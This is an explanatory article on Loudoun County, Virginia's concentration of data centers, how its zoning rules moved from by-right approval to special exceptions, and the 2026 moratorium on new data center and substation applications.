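# The moratorium on new data centers in Loudoun County, Virginia

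## Loudoun County, its data centers and who decides what is built

Loudoun County, in northern Virginia about 30 miles west of Washington, D.C., has about 250 data centers, the largest concentration in the world. On 22 July 2026, its governing body, the Board of Supervisors, told county staff to prepare a moratorium, a temporary halt to applications for new data centers and the electrical substations that supply them. The board adopted a moratorium on 17 November 2026. Its 12-month term began on 15 September, so ten months remained when the board voted. *Virginia’s Loudoun County Pauses Data Centers Building for 12 Months* (Cornfield, 2026) therefore gives the full term, while *Loudoun County leaders approve 10-month pause on data center applications* (Yurrita, 2026) gives the time remaining.

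### What a data center is

A data center is an industrial building full of computers that store, process and send data for people elsewhere. Email, video streaming, card payments and AI chatbots all run in such buildings. Much of the state's information about them comes from *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024), a report by the Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission (JLARC), which studies state policy for Virginia's legislature. Some data centers belong to a bank or an insurer that keeps its own machines there. In others, the owner rents out space, often to twenty or more tenants. The largest, called hyperscale, serve large technology companies such as Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft.

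Most of the data centers look like warehouses from the street, but they use much more electricity, both to run the computers and to cool them. JLARC found that a small data center needs five to 20 megawatts and a large one needs 100 or more. A Virginia town of 10,000 people uses about 10 megawatts, so one large data center can need as much power as ten such towns.

Demand for data centers was already climbing with cloud computing, in which companies rent computing power over the internet instead of keeping their own machines. Then OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Training an AI model can occupy thousands of specialized processors for weeks or months, and answering users' questions takes more processors for as long as the model is in use. According to NOTUS's *How Northern Virginia Became ‘Data Center Alley’*, companies like Google, Amazon and Microsoft began spending hundreds of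 billions of dollars a year on new data centers.

### Why they gathered around Ashburn

Loudoun's data center cluster goes back to an internet exchange, a place where separate networks connect to exchange traffic directly. In 1992 three network providers (Alternet, PSINet and Sprint ICM) joined with Metropolitan Fiber Systems to form one of the first, MAE-East. *Data Center Boom* (Murph, 2026) places it in an office building in Tysons Corner, in neighboring Fairfax County. In 1993 the National Science Foundation, a federal agency, gave MAE-East a grant that made it one of the four original Network Access Points, the official connection points of the early internet.

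America Online (AOL), the dial-up service through which many Americans first went online, drew the network west. In 1996 AOL announced it would move its headquarters from Tysons to a site near Ashburn, an unincorporated community in eastern Loudoun. Hunley, in *The Legacy of AOL*, describes an employee who drove out to the site, found cedar trees and open farmland, and wept. Other companies ran fiber-optic cable out to AOL. Buddy Rizer, the county's economic development director, explained why in Route Fifty's *How data centers power Virginia's Loudoun County* (2018): "AOL was the internet and the internet was AOL for most people." The exchange followed AOL, its biggest neighbor, to Loudoun in 1998, according to the Washington Examiner's *How Loudoun County's commercial tax base initiative*.

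Equinix, a company that rents out data center space, built its first data center nearby in the same years. The cluster then kept growing because each network that joined gave others more reason to come. Networks in the same place can exchange traffic there without paying to carry it to another city. Being close also reduces the time data takes to travel, and even a small delay matters for financial transactions.

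The dot-com crash of 2000 left Loudoun with empty buildings and a great deal of unused fiber in the ground. Rizer, who joined the county in 2007, set out to sell them. He flew around the country to pitch Loudoun to Amazon, Microsoft and others, and the county cut its approval process to about six months. The state helped by exempting data center equipment from sales tax. *How Virginia Became the Data Center Capital of the World*, by VEDP, the state agency that courts investors, reports that Virginia greatly expanded its existing exemption in 2010, the year after Apple chose North Carolina over Virginia for a $1 billion data center. That expansion probably explains why some accounts say the exemption began in 2008 and others say 2010.

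JLARC credits the region's rise to its fiber, its cheap and reliable energy, available land, nearby customers and the tax exemption, without ranking them. They cannot all explain the same thing, though. The exemption applies across Virginia, so it may account for a company's choosing Virginia over North Carolina, but it does not account for Ashburn. The fiber does, and so does a county government that went looking for this particular industry. (Rizer stresses the recruiting, as one would expect from the man who did it.)

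Loudoun County permitted about six data centers a year until 2013, according to *Data Centers in Loudoun*, a primer from the Piedmont Environmental Council, a conservation group that wants a statewide pause on new ones. The average rose to 14 a year from 2014 to 2023, and the buildings got bigger. Cloud computing started the boom, which AI later sped up. By 2016, six years before ChatGPT, Loudoun already had the largest concentration of data centers in the world.

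AI may not need to be in Ashburn in particular. Remote parts of Virginia struggle to attract ordinary data centers because they are far from customers, but JLARC thought they might compete for some AI work, such as training. A slower connection matters less for training because no users are waiting for a response.

### How large the cluster is

The county's promoters named the area around Ashburn "Data Center Alley" in 2008. In July 2026, Loudoun had over 250 data centers with 53 million square feet of floor space, more than double the 2021 figure, according to w.media's *Data center capital Loudoun County moves to pause new data center builds* (2026). Murph gives about 250 buildings and 51 million square feet. Either total is nearly two square miles, or a little over 200,000 square feet per building. In 2018, Route Fifty put the total at 10 million square feet.

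Counts of the buildings vary much more than estimates of their floor area. The Central Pines Regional Council in North Carolina has published slides on data center growth that give a count of about 200 data centers in 30 square miles. A consultant's study for the county found 162 with building permits in 2023. The Piedmont Environmental Council, which cites that study, considers the number of approved buildings still unclear and has asked for a public inventory.

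The counts differ partly because the number of data centers grew between one count and the next, and partly because people count different things. In November 2026, the data center tracker Cleanview (2026) listed 358 data centers operating in Virginia, 109 under construction and 386 planned, on a total of 253 campuses, which are groups of buildings that share a site. A reporter could correctly give the state's total as 253 by counting campuses, 358 by counting operating data centers, 467 by adding those under construction, or 853 by also adding those planned. Loudoun's total varies in the same way.

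Writers also use "data center alley" for different areas. NOTUS applies it to Loudoun, Prince William and Fairfax counties, which together have more than 300 data centers, while others mean only the strip around Ashburn. There is some reason to doubt the best-known statistic about the place, that 70 percent of the world's internet traffic flows through it. People were already citing that figure by 2018 and still repeat it in 2026, though the number and size of data centers elsewhere have changed enormously. VEDP describes the traffic as what "is either created or passes through" Data Center Alley, and offers no measurement.

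### The people who decide

Virginia has no statewide rules on where data centers may go, according to States Newsroom's *Loudoun County, other Virginia localities consider hitting the brakes* (2026). Local governments write their own rules and decide whether to approve individual projects.

Loudoun's Board of Supervisors has the final say on most of these decisions. It has nine members: a chair elected countywide and eight supervisors who each represent a district. When all are present, five votes pass a motion. The board adopts the county's land-use rules and votes on projects that need its approval. Phyllis Randall is the chair. Michael Turner, the vice chair, has written a long white paper on how the data center industry grew in the county. Juli Briskman, who represents the Algonkian District, proposed the moratorium.

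The Planning Commission, a panel of appointed residents, reviews proposals before the board does. It holds public hearings and then recommends approval or refusal, but the board can ignore its recommendation. In July 2026, for example, the commission's agenda included a plan for three data centers off Shaw Road in Sterling.

County planners and engineers check applications, write reports for the commission and the board, and draft changes to the rules. They also decide some kinds of application themselves, without a vote. The county attorney advises the supervisors but does not vote, and the attorney's office had to supply a legal analysis of the proposed moratorium by 15 September.

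### One building, from plan to power

Suppose a company owns twenty empty acres near Ashburn and wants to build a 250,000-square-foot data center that will need 100 megawatts. About 50 people would work there full time if the building matches JLARC's figures for a typical one of that size.

The company might begin with the **comprehensive plan**, the board's long-range statement of how it wants the county's land used. Loudoun's current plan dates from 2019. If the plan marks the area for industry, the company has a stronger case but no right to build, because the plan guides later decisions without binding anyone.

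The **zoning ordinance** does bind. It is the county law that divides the land into districts and fixes, for each district, what an owner may build there and under what limits on matters such as height and distance from the neighbors. The board adopted the current version in December 2023. Say the company's twenty acres are in the district called Industrial Park. (On land in a residential district, the company would first have to ask the board for a rezoning, which moves a parcel from one district to another. Owners who ask for one often offer "proffers", binding promises about what they will build.)

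Until March 2025 the company could have used **by-right approval**. The ordinance then listed data centers among the permitted uses in that district, so staff would only have checked that the application met the requirements. In a notice to residents who had asked why so many data centers were going up, Loudoun County explained that it must approve a by-right application that satisfies the ordinance, and that neither the Planning Commission nor the board reviews it. People living next to the twenty acres would have had no hearing at which to object.

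The board ended by-right approval for new data center proposals on 18 March 2025, though some projects already in progress kept it. New proposals now need a **special exception**, which is permission for one particular project. Loudoun County requires one for data centers in the Industrial Park district and in two districts for heavier industry. Staff review the proposal, the Planning Commission holds a hearing and makes a recommendation, and the board then holds its own hearing and votes. Supervisors can refuse the project or agree on conditions, such as a noise limit. Meeting every written standard used to guarantee approval, but the board can now reject a design that does so by a vote of five to four.

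If the company wins the vote, it still has to submit a **site plan**, a detailed engineering drawing that shows the exact position of the building, driveways, storm drains and backup generators. Staff check the plan against the ordinance and any conditions the board attached, and the company cannot get building permits until they approve it. There is no hearing at this stage. The July motion covered site plans as well as other data center applications. This mattered because by-right data centers also need site plans, so a halt could affect them even though they don't need special exceptions.

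Electricity travels long distances on transmission lines at a voltage far too high for any customer's equipment. A **substation** lowers the voltage to a usable level, and a building that draws 100 megawatts may well need one next door. The board decides whether a substation may go ahead, while the State Corporation Commission, which regulates Virginia's utilities, decides on the transmission lines that run to it.

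On 5 November 2026, twelve days before it adopted the moratorium, the board voted 6-3 to approve the Golden Substation, which the utility Dominion Energy wants to build in Sterling. The State Corporation Commission had already approved the overhead lines from Golden to another substation, Mars, and the supervisors had no power to stop those (All Virginia News, *Loudoun supervisors approve Dominion Golden Substation 6-3*, 2026). The board could therefore approve the imaginary data center's building but leave it without grid power by refusing a substation. Even with every approval, the data center might not get power promptly. Vantage Data Centers, which has a campus in Sterling, learned that Dominion could not supply it until 2040, and has been running the site on gas turbines.

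## How data centers lost automatic approval

The county's 1993 zoning ordinance did not mention data centers. When companies began to propose them, the zoning administrator, who interprets the ordinance, had to decide which listed use they most resembled, and in 2000 chose offices. From then on, a company could build a data center by right, meaning with automatic approval, wherever the ordinance allowed an office park.

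Office parks were a "hot trend" at the time, according to *Loudoun County, Virginia*, a white paper by the board's vice chair, Michael Turner (2025). Turner told Murph that the county meant office parks to be "nestled in among residential neighborhoods", and the administrator's decision let data centers go there too.

### From interpretation to ordinance

Data centers first appeared in the ordinance in 2003, when the board revised it to match a new comprehensive plan. In 2014 the board passed an amendment that defined "data center" and made it a by-right use in five of the county's 41 zoning districts. Until then, by-right approval had depended on how an administrator had once classified the buildings.

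Turner lists the 2014 amendment as a measure on "sight, setback, sound", while the Piedmont Environmental Council considers it a streamlining meant to encourage growth. According to Murph, whose account reconciles the two, the board adopted design standards but left out significant noise testing and large setbacks (the distance between a building and the property line), both of which residents had raised at a public session. The number of data centers permitted each year more than doubled afterwards, but the amendment is unlikely to be the whole reason, because cloud computing was growing everywhere in those years.

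The rule also made land more valuable. *Data Center Growth and Energy Constraints* (Turner, 2025), a set of slides, gives a price of $2 million to $3 million an acre for land zoned for data centers and $200,000 to $300,000 for other land. Owners of qualifying office land had a strong reason to sell to data center companies, and some buyers tore down the offices already there. Turner told Murph that industrial land began to run out in 2015. By 2022, companies were building on office and research sites near homes, including some sites they had bought years before.

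### The first limits, 2022 and 2023

In February 2022, a staff memo from Loudoun County (2022) recommended stronger standards for data centers, which staff wanted to develop with the industry. The board's Transportation and Land Use Committee, chaired by Turner, then held three meetings between May and July on where data centers should go. Data Center Frontier's *Loudoun County Prepares New Rules for Where Data Centers Should Be Built* reports that Turner apologized to the industry for what he called a miscommunication and said the county needed its input.

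On 20 September 2022 the board adopted most of the committee's recommendations. *Loudoun County, Virginia, Board Revises Data Center Policies and Regulations* (2022), an alert from McGuireWoods, a law firm with data center clients, describes the two main ones. Staff were to draft rules keeping new data centers out of three suburban "place types", the comprehensive plan's categories of land. They were also to write standards for the buildings' design and distance from homes. The vote did not immediately change the law. The firm expected the plan amendments alone to take 12 to 18 months, with zoning changes to follow.

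Some of the work went into a general rewrite of the zoning ordinance, which the board approved in December 2023. The new ordinance tightened the construction standards and required a special exception for data centers on land zoned for office parks or for research and development parks. The board had therefore reversed the main part of the 2000 decision, which allowed data centers wherever office parks could go, fifteen months before the better-known vote of March 2025. Data centers could still be built by right in the industrial districts.

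But the rewrite came four years after the 2019 comprehensive plan it was supposed to carry out. Turner blames the pandemic for the delay, during which companies were starting to use their by-right options. The board also let any application the county had accepted by the adoption date proceed under the old rules. The Piedmont Environmental Council argues in *Loudoun Proposes Changes to Get a Handle On Data Center Development*, a message to supporters, that companies hurried to file in time and that the board lost much of its control as a result.

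By-right approval weakened the board even when a project came to a vote, as happened in March 2024. A company wanted to build 4.9 million square feet of data centers, needing 600 megawatts, next to a residential neighborhood. (Turner's slides give 2.9 million.) The supervisors refused, then approved 1.3 million square feet, the amount the company could have built by right. In return, they kept the environmental promises attached to the larger plan, but they could not have reduced the project below 1.3 million square feet by voting no.

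### The vote of 18 March 2025

In February 2024 the board approved a project to end by-right approval in Phase 1 and write new standards in Phase 2. In July 2024 it voted to advance the Phase 1 amendments. The Planning Commission was then scheduled to start on them in September, and the board to hold its first hearing in December, according to McGuireWoods' *Loudoun County, Va., Moves to Restrict Data Center Development* (2024).

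The commission took longer than that. The Chamber of Commerce and data center developers proposed exceptions and delays. The commission finally recommended that the board reject Phase 1, and offered six alternatives. The board held its hearing on 12 February 2025. On 18 March it voted seven to two to end by-right approval, against the commission's advice.

Supervisors Caleb Kershner, a Republican, and Kristen Umstattd, a Democrat, voted no, as they had in July. Kershner said companies had invested millions of dollars relying on the ordinance, and called the change "Loudoun County Zoning roulette", according to Janney (2025) in *Loudoun County supervisors shake up data center regulations*. He predicted that the industry would eventually leave. Umstattd objected to taking by-right options from businesses that had invested in the county, and reminded colleagues of the revenue the industry brings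 in.

Matthew Letourneau, who had consistently supported data centers in suitable places, voted for the change because too many were in unsuitable ones. Phyllis Randall, the chair, said residents who complained used to be satisfied when she explained what data centers did for their tax rate, but now they told her, "I will pay more. Stop building these."

In a separate 5-4 vote that night, the board exempted some applications already under review. By-right approval also survives in a few places where the county administers land under earlier zoning ordinances, according to the Piedmont Environmental Council. Cury's *Whose Town Hall Was It?* identifies one such parcel in Purcellville, in western Loudoun, with 18 undeveloped acres whose 1993 industrial zoning permits data centers by right. Randall had just told a town hall that western Loudoun had no zoning for data centers.

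### The argument over who is to blame

At that town hall, on 6 July 2026, Randall traced the county's position back to the 2000 decision. She did so again in an interview on the radio station WAMU on 4 September. *Audio* (lowkell, 2026), a post on the blog Blue Virginia, excerpts the interview at length. Randall said that officials in 2000 did not know what data centers were or how intrusive they would be, and that the "big mistake" was to allow them wherever offices could go, which put them close to homes.

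She made a broader claim at the town hall, that all the data centers approved through 2025 were by-right developments. Cury sets against it a count by the Piedmont Environmental Council. Over the last decade, the board approved 38 rezonings explicitly for data centers and another 36 that made them possible. The two statements may be less contradictory than they look. Once the board has rezoned a parcel to a district that permits data centers, staff can approve the building itself by right. But in those cases the supervisors had voted to put the land in that district, so they can hardly say the decision was never theirs. (Randall did vote against one of the largest, True North, in 2018.)

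David Reid, a Democrat like Randall who represents part of Loudoun in Virginia's House of Delegates, answered her in an op-ed. All Virginia News' *David Reid Responds to Phyllis Randall on Data Center Responsibilities* (2026) summarized it on 15 October 2026. The op-ed may be older, since the summary places it after a town hall Randall hosted. Reid objected to her shifting attention to the state legislature and to an unelected official from twenty-six years earlier, and distinguished the state's responsibilities from the county's. The summary gives little of his reasoning. In VAFREE's *Delegate David Reid Interview*, he criticizes Loudoun's approach and says two other Virginia counties, Mecklenburg and Botetourt, are handling data centers "the right way".

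An earlier opinion piece, WTOP's *Viewpoint* (2023), also blamed Loudoun for data centers in the wrong places. It objects to possible data centers near Broadlands, a development of more than 3,000 homes, in a spot that had no data centers and has housing on three sides. The county's admirers agree that it was responsible. In a March 2025 letter to the board, Chamber of Commerce president Tony Howard praised its "early and aggressive efforts" to attract the industry as a master class in economic development. Turner adds that the board fully supported the 2008 recruiting campaign.

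Randall is right about location. The 2000 decision opened land near houses to data centers by treating them as offices, a label that no longer fits, and companies that bought such land could rely on the decision for years. But it explains less of the industry's overall growth. Supervisors revised the ordinance in 2003, 2014 and 2023, and each time they left by-right approval at least partly in place. They also recruited the industry and rezoned land for it. In March 2025, Randall described the old understanding as "we would say 'yes' to data centers all day long", provided they stayed away from homes and scenic areas. The state limited the board's choices in some ways, but it did not stop the board from ending by-right approval when seven supervisors wanted to.

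### What an applicant does now

The table compares the steps that the imaginary company with twenty acres in the Industrial Park district would have faced before and after the vote. It leaves out the exempted projects and any rezoning the land might need.

| Step | Before 18 March 2025 | Since 18 March 2025 | Who can refuse, and why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission for the use | The company already had it under the ordinance | The company applies for a special exception | Nobody at this step |
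| Staff review of the proposal | None | Staff assess the proposal and report on it | Nobody; staff advise |
| Planning Commission | None | The commission holds a public hearing and makes a recommendation | Nobody; the commission advises |
| Board of Supervisors | None | The board holds a public hearing and votes | The board, if it judges the project unsuitable |
| Site plan | Staff check it against the ordinance | Staff check it against the ordinance and the board's conditions | Staff, if the plan breaks a written rule |
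| Building permits | Staff issue them after approving the site plan | The same | Staff, if the plans break a written rule |

The site plan check was never a formality. Loudoun County's *Zoning Ordinance* (2024) contains several pages of standards for data centers, and they are strictest beside housing:

- The building must stand at least 200 feet from the shared property line. If it is within 400 feet, its upper part must step back at least 15 feet, starting at the top of the second story or at 40 feet, whichever is lower.
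- Windows and similar openings must make up at least 30 percent of each main façade, though planted walls can replace up to half of that. The façade must also change in material, color or some other respect at regular intervals, so that neighbors do not face one long blank wall.
- Outdoor mechanical equipment needs a sound-absorbing barrier on all four sides, and the company must follow the county's rules on noise studies.
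- The operator may test backup generators only from 11 a.m. to 5 p.m. between October and April, and only from 5 p.m. to 7 a.m. between May and September. (The summer hours run through the night, which is odd in a rule headed "Generator Noise" unless the purpose is to keep exhaust out of the afternoon heat.)

Under by-right approval, staff could enforce the 200-foot requirement but could not refuse a building on the grounds that the neighborhood already had enough data centers. Supervisors can now consider that kind of objection.

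The comprehensive plan helps the board defend a refusal. McGuireWoods' *Loudoun County Eliminates By-Right Use for Data Centers, Increasing Development Hurdles* (2025) explains that Phase 1 changed data centers from a "core" or "complementary" use to a "conditional" one in several place types. An applicant in those areas can no longer cite the plan as evidence that the county wants a data center there. But Randall told the July town hall that state law bars the board from denying a data center solely because there is not enough electric power.

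Applications that need a board vote can take years. Quantum Park, a proposal to add data centers to Verizon's campus on Waxpool Road, has a case number from 2023. In July 2026 the Piedmont Environmental Council listed the board's decision on it as due on 20 October.

### Phase 2 and its timetable

Phase 1 gave the board the power to refuse a data center but left the standards for a good one to Phase 2. The board approved the project plan on 16 September 2025, according to Loudoun County's *Phase 1* page.

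The vote count is less certain. *Loudoun BOS approves Phase 2 of data center plan* (Clifton, 2025) gives it as 8-0-1, which means no votes against, but also reports that Umstattd opposed the motion. The county's page gives no tally, so Umstattd may have voted no or abstained, but the motion passed comfortably either way.

The plan covers most of what neighbors complain about. Staff will review the rules on noise, building height, parking, lighting and landscaping. They will also define substations more clearly and consider how substations look from nearby. They will study whether to regulate on-site power generation and battery storage, which matter more as companies find they cannot get enough electricity from the grid. Supervisor Laura TeKrony wanted the work on noise to focus on data centers rather than produce rules for the entire county. Turner asked staff to consider a more extensive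 environmental rating for new buildings.

Phase 2's full name is "Data Center Standards and Locations", but Abdul Jaffari, the project manager, told the board that it "does not have a mapping component". Staff will change the wording of the rules without redrawing the county's maps. The supervisors added one instruction about location, asking for a policy against data centers in most of the Transition Policy Area, which is meant for less intensive development. The policy would make exceptions for two industrial place types.

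TeKrony said that an earlier proposal there, Dulles Cloud South, would have allowed 56 million square feet of data centers, more than the whole county has now. The county attorney, Leo Rogers, advised that adopting the motion would give the board "a justifiable basis" for refusing such an application even before Phase 2 was complete. His advice suggests that written standards help even a board that can already refuse applications, because a refusal is easier to defend when the applicant had notice of the reason.

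Phase 2 may do less for people who already live beside a data center. The project focuses on proposals that need a special exception, and Jaffari said that staff wanted to avoid placing an "unintended burden" on existing data centers.

In March 2025, staff expected Phase 2 to take about 14 months. The board postponed its vote on the work program to 15 April, and *Loudoun County, Virginia, Eliminates By-Right Data Center Development* (Schneider and Stolley, 2025) still gave the same estimate that month. Fourteen months from mid-April would have been June 2026. But the board did not approve the project plan until September 2025, and by then Jaffari expected to finish in the last quarter of 2026, with a final vote perhaps in December. He warned that any delay, even one extra work session, could push it into 2027.

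The period from September 2025 to December 2026 is 15 months, so the estimated time for the work had barely grown. Most of the delay came from the five months between April and September 2025, before the board had approved a plan.

Meanwhile, companies could keep applying for special exceptions, and supervisors would have to judge the applications largely by standards the board had adopted in 2023. Juli Briskman proposed the moratorium to stop that. She told News From The States she wanted to "put a pause on all of it" until the county had dealt with the standards it was working on. The moratorium lasts until mid-September 2027, nine months after the December 2026 target, which allows time for the delay Jaffari had warned about.

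## The moratorium, from the July motion to the November vote

Briskman's motion passed six to one on 22 July 2026, with two of the nine supervisors absent or not voting. The motion did not stop any applications by itself. Staff first had to bring the board a proposal, which the supervisors would take up on 15 September.

Accounts of the motion differ. According to Venable's *Data Center Moratoria Spread Across the DMV* (2026), a law firm alert on Washington, D.C., Maryland and Virginia, staff were to study a pause on processing all data center applications, including substations. The pause would last until the county finished its new zoning standards in spring 2027. *Data Centers in Northern Virginia* (Barrett, 2026) describes a vote to study whether a moratorium was legal. But w.media, citing a press release, reports that staff were to return with an agenda item "establishing a pause". By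 that account, the supervisors had already chosen a moratorium and wanted to know how to impose one, which fits better with what they did next.

Briskman said that residents had asked for it. "The community has basically been begging us to do something," she told States Newsroom, and she complained that big corporations had been able to "run roughshod over the county." In the same interview, she acknowledged that the county had gained from them, saying it had fully funded its schools, put millions of dollars into housing and built a $16 million crisis center in two years. But residents did not think the money made up for the harm, and she thought the county relied on it too heavily and should diversify its economy.

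A one-year halt addresses the first complaint better than the second, because staff can finish a set of zoning standards in a year but the county can hardly build up other industries in that time. Briskman also spoke of "unchecked growth", which was no longer quite accurate. For sixteen months, nearly every new proposal had needed a board vote, and the supervisors could refuse any they disliked.

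### Spring Valley

The Planning Commission considered one of those proposals the next day. The developer Active Infrastructure wanted to build the Spring Valley Technology Park on 325 acres along Evergreen Mills Road in the Ashburn District. It planned 12 data centers with up to 3.25 million square feet of floor space, three substations and a large energy storage facility.

Cury reports in *Planning Commission Recommends Denial of Spring Valley Data Center Proposal* that the commission voted 6-0, with three members absent, to recommend that the board deny the proposal. Barrett lists the campus as "rejected", but the board still had to make the final decision.

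The site is in the Transition Policy Area, where the comprehensive plan calls for large residential lots, farms and open space. Active Infrastructure needed a rezoning from a residential district to Industrial Park and several special exceptions. It also asked for relief from some of the standards that protect neighbors, including the required distance from homes and the requirement that a building's upper part step back. Some buildings would have been 100 feet tall, in an area planned for heights of about 45 feet.

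County planners recommended rejecting the proposal, calling it a fundamental departure from the plan. They also raised unresolved problems with roads, emergency access, wetlands and the Goose Creek watershed, which feeds a drinking water reservoir for eastern Loudoun.

Antonio Calabrese, the developer's lawyer, said that nobody would see or hear the campus except from the air. He argued that the usual data center sites are too small for so much screening. Joe Payne, who spoke for a homeowners' association with 225 homes across from the site, countered that a project that needed this much hiding did not belong there. Several commissioners agreed that the design was good but the location was wrong.

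Sixty-eight residents signed up to speak, and nearly 50 stayed until their turns came late in the evening. All but one opposed the project. A nine-year-old put a sapling on the applicant's table and asked the commissioners to "measure twice and then decide to pause".

Planners and commissioners said at the hearing that Spring Valley was a bad fit under the existing rules. This is only weak evidence that Loudoun did not need a moratorium, because Spring Valley was an easy case. The developer wanted an industrial campus on land the county had planned for houses and farms. The comprehensive plan gives less help with a data center on industrial land near homes. There the supervisors have to decide how much noise or height is too much, and Phase 2 is supposed to give them better standards for that.

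Even an application that is easy to refuse takes staff a lot of work. Loudoun Wildlife's *Spring Valley Technology Park* (2025), a conservation group's appeal for public comments, gives the application number as LEGI-2024-0074. If the number reflects the year of filing, the county had the application for more than a year and a half before it reached the commission. Staff who review applications like this one have less time to write new standards, though Briskman did not make that argument in her interview.

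### From September to November

While staff worked on the proposal, Loudoun County was still telling residents that a blanket refusal to approve data centers would be illegal, because the board must consider each application on its merits. FOX 5 DC's *Loudoun County weighs data center pause as Spanberger opposes statewide ban* quotes that position alongside the board's request that staff find a way to pause applications. Virginia's governor, Abigail Spanberger, opposed a statewide ban, so the county could not expect the state to settle the matter.

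The supervisors were also considering whether to set an expiration date for 23 projects they had exempted from the 2025 rule. On 1 September they postponed the vote to get the county attorney's opinion, according to FOX 5 DC's *Loudoun County delays vote on proposal*. FOX 5 DC's *Vote delayed on proposal to halt Loudoun County data center projects* reports that they wanted to avoid lawsuits.

On 15 September the board advanced a proposal for a 12-month moratorium (Yurrita, 2026, *Loudoun County supervisors advance 12-month data center moratorium*). The July motion, as Venable describes it, would have kept the pause in place until the new standards were ready, however long they took. The fixed length in the September proposal let companies plan around an end date and made it easier for the county to argue that the halt was temporary. But if staff took longer than a year to finish the standards,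 the board would have to vote again to keep the moratorium going.

The board took another two months to hold the final vote, and legal risk is the most likely reason. County attorney Leo Rogers had advised in July that Virginia allows moratoria only in narrow circumstances, and the board had just delayed its other data center measure over the same concern.

The board kept making decisions about the industry in the meantime. In late October, Amazon gave up plans for a large data center because of opposition from Loudoun officials, according to ServerNews' *Округ Лаудон в «Аллее дата-центров» ввёл годовой мораторий на подачу заявок* (2026), a Russian summary of a report in the trade publication Data Center Dynamics. On 5 November, the board approved the Golden Substation.

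### The vote of 17 November

The board adopted the moratorium by seven votes to one, with one abstention, so all nine supervisors were present and at least one who had not voted for the July motion voted for the moratorium. ServerNews reports the tally without names.

Twelve days earlier, the supervisors had approved the Golden substation six to three, with Randall, Briskman and TeKrony opposed, according to All Virginia News. At least four of the seven votes for the moratorium must therefore have come from supervisors who had voted for Golden. Voting to halt substation applications in general was not necessarily inconsistent with approving Golden, because its supporters said the grid needed it.

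The board backdated the 12-month moratorium to 15 September, the night it had advanced the proposal, so ten months remained after the November vote. Backdating also removed any advantage from filing during the two months between the votes. Loudoun had reason to expect a rush to file because, according to the Piedmont Environmental Council, one had preceded the 2023 zoning ordinance.

The moratorium concerns applications, though Cornfield's headline, "Pauses Data Centers Building", could be read to mean that construction had to stop. ServerNews counts 245 data centers operating or under construction in Loudoun and does not report that the board halted work on any of them.

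The moratorium should end in mid-September 2027. By July 2026, the county expected to finish Phase 2 in spring 2027 instead of December 2026. This shortens the time between the end of Phase 2 and the end of the moratorium from nine months to between three and six, and another delay of the same length would eliminate it.

ServerNews reports that the county will need several more months after the moratorium ends to work through the accumulated applications. For some companies, the delay will therefore be closer to a year and a half than to the ten months reported in headlines.

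At the November meeting, a representative of the Data Center Coalition, the industry's trade group, warned the supervisors against a sharp change of course. The coalition predicted that a moratorium would create uncertainty, provoke lawsuits and disrupt investment plans.

The complaint about uncertainty is partly justified. A company that bought industrial land in 2024 has probably since lost by-right approval, and now cannot get a special exception for at least ten months. After that, it will face standards that staff have not finished writing. But the November vote can't have been much of a surprise, because the board had been working on stricter rules since early 2024 and had openly discussed a moratorium for four months.

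The moratorium may not disrupt investment by a company that faces a long wait for grid power, as Vantage did. But a company that already has land, customers and a promise of electricity could lose a great deal from a year's delay in zoning. The strength of the warning about lawsuits depends on whether Virginia law allows the moratorium.

### The 33 pending applications

The county had 33 active applications for data centers and substations when the board voted, according to ServerNews.

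| What the application is for | Number |
|---|---|
| Data centers only | 10 |
| Substations not solely for grid reliability | 12 |
| A substation for grid reliability | 1 |
| Data centers and substations together | 10 |
| Total | 33 |

Of the 33 applications, 20 include data centers and 23 include substations, so a moratorium that left out substations would have missed 13 applications. It would also have let utilities keep adding equipment for data centers while the board decided where data centers should go.

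The total does not show how much construction the applications involve, because a single application can cover a whole campus. Spring Valley alone would have 12 data centers and three substations.

It is less clear whether the moratorium freezes these 33 applications or only blocks new ones. ServerNews says that the board stopped accepting new applications, which would let the county continue to review the ones it already had. Cornfield says that supervisors voted to delay approvals, and EcoPortal's *Loudoun County en Virginia frena durante un año la aprobación* (2026) also describes a halt to approvals, which would affect pending applications too.

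A freeze seems more likely. The July motion, in Venable's account, was about *processing* applications, and an application needs processing whether it arrived last week or two years ago. The backlog that ServerNews expects in September 2027 also makes more sense if applications are sitting in the county's files. If staff spent the year deciding the existing 33 and turned away all new ones, there would be little left to work through. (There could still be a backlog if the county accepted new applications and put them aside, so this is not proof.)

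### What happens to a particular project

If the imaginary company with twenty acres in the Industrial Park district applies for a special exception in January 2027, it will not get a decision before mid-September. Because the moratorium was backdated, the same is true if the company applied in October 2026, before the board had adopted anything. Once the moratorium ends, the application will have to wait behind older ones, then go through staff review and two public hearings, so the board might well not vote until 2028. The company also has to decide whether to pay for a detailed design now, when Phase 2 could change the rules on noise, height and landscaping before anyone reviews it.

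Suppose instead that the company applied for its special exception in early 2026. If the moratorium covers only new applications, staff and the Planning Commission can keep reviewing the company's application and the board can vote on it. If the moratorium also freezes pending applications, the review and the vote must wait until September 2027, even if the company has already had its first hearing.

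A freeze would not hurt every applicant. If the board had not yet decided on Spring Valley, for example, a freeze would postpone a vote that the developer would probably lose. The developer would have time to change the design or wait for different supervisors, and the neighbors who stayed late to oppose the project would have to come back to oppose it again.

A company still needs a site plan after the board approves its project, so a moratorium on the terms of the July motion would have stopped companies with approved projects too. ServerNews's account of the November measure mentions only applications for data centers and substations. Its count of 33 also looks small for a list that includes site plans, since the 23 exempted projects alone were still unbuilt in September, though some of them may have had their site plans approved by then.

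The board may therefore have dropped site plans between July and November. It would have had good reason to, because a company at the site plan stage has often spent heavily, relying on an approval or on the ordinance itself. Such a company would have a stronger complaint about being stopped than one that had only asked for permission.

Substations for grid reliability are the most likely exception to the moratorium. A utility may need one to prevent overloads or outages at existing homes and businesses, so a year's delay could hurt people who have nothing to do with data centers. ServerNews does not report an exemption, and Cornfield refers to electrical substations in general. But the county's list separates the one reliability substation from the 12 that are "not solely" for reliability, which would be useful mainly if the board meant to treat them differently.

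If there is an exemption, people will argue about which substations qualify. Golden's supporters called it a reliability project that eastern Loudoun needed to meet growing demand. But the board approved it only after Dominion agreed to supply Vantage's data center campus in about two years, roughly 12 years sooner than planned, according to All Virginia News. Much of the growth in demand comes from data centers, so a substation can both keep power reliable for existing customers and provide capacity for more data centers.

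## The projects exempted from the 2025 rule

Loudoun has 23 unbuilt data center projects that can go ahead without a public hearing or a board vote. They are exempt under a grandfathering resolution that the supervisors passed the same night they ended by-right approval in March 2025. The resolution lets some companies that had already applied continue under the old rules. In September 2026, two supervisors tried to end the exemption.

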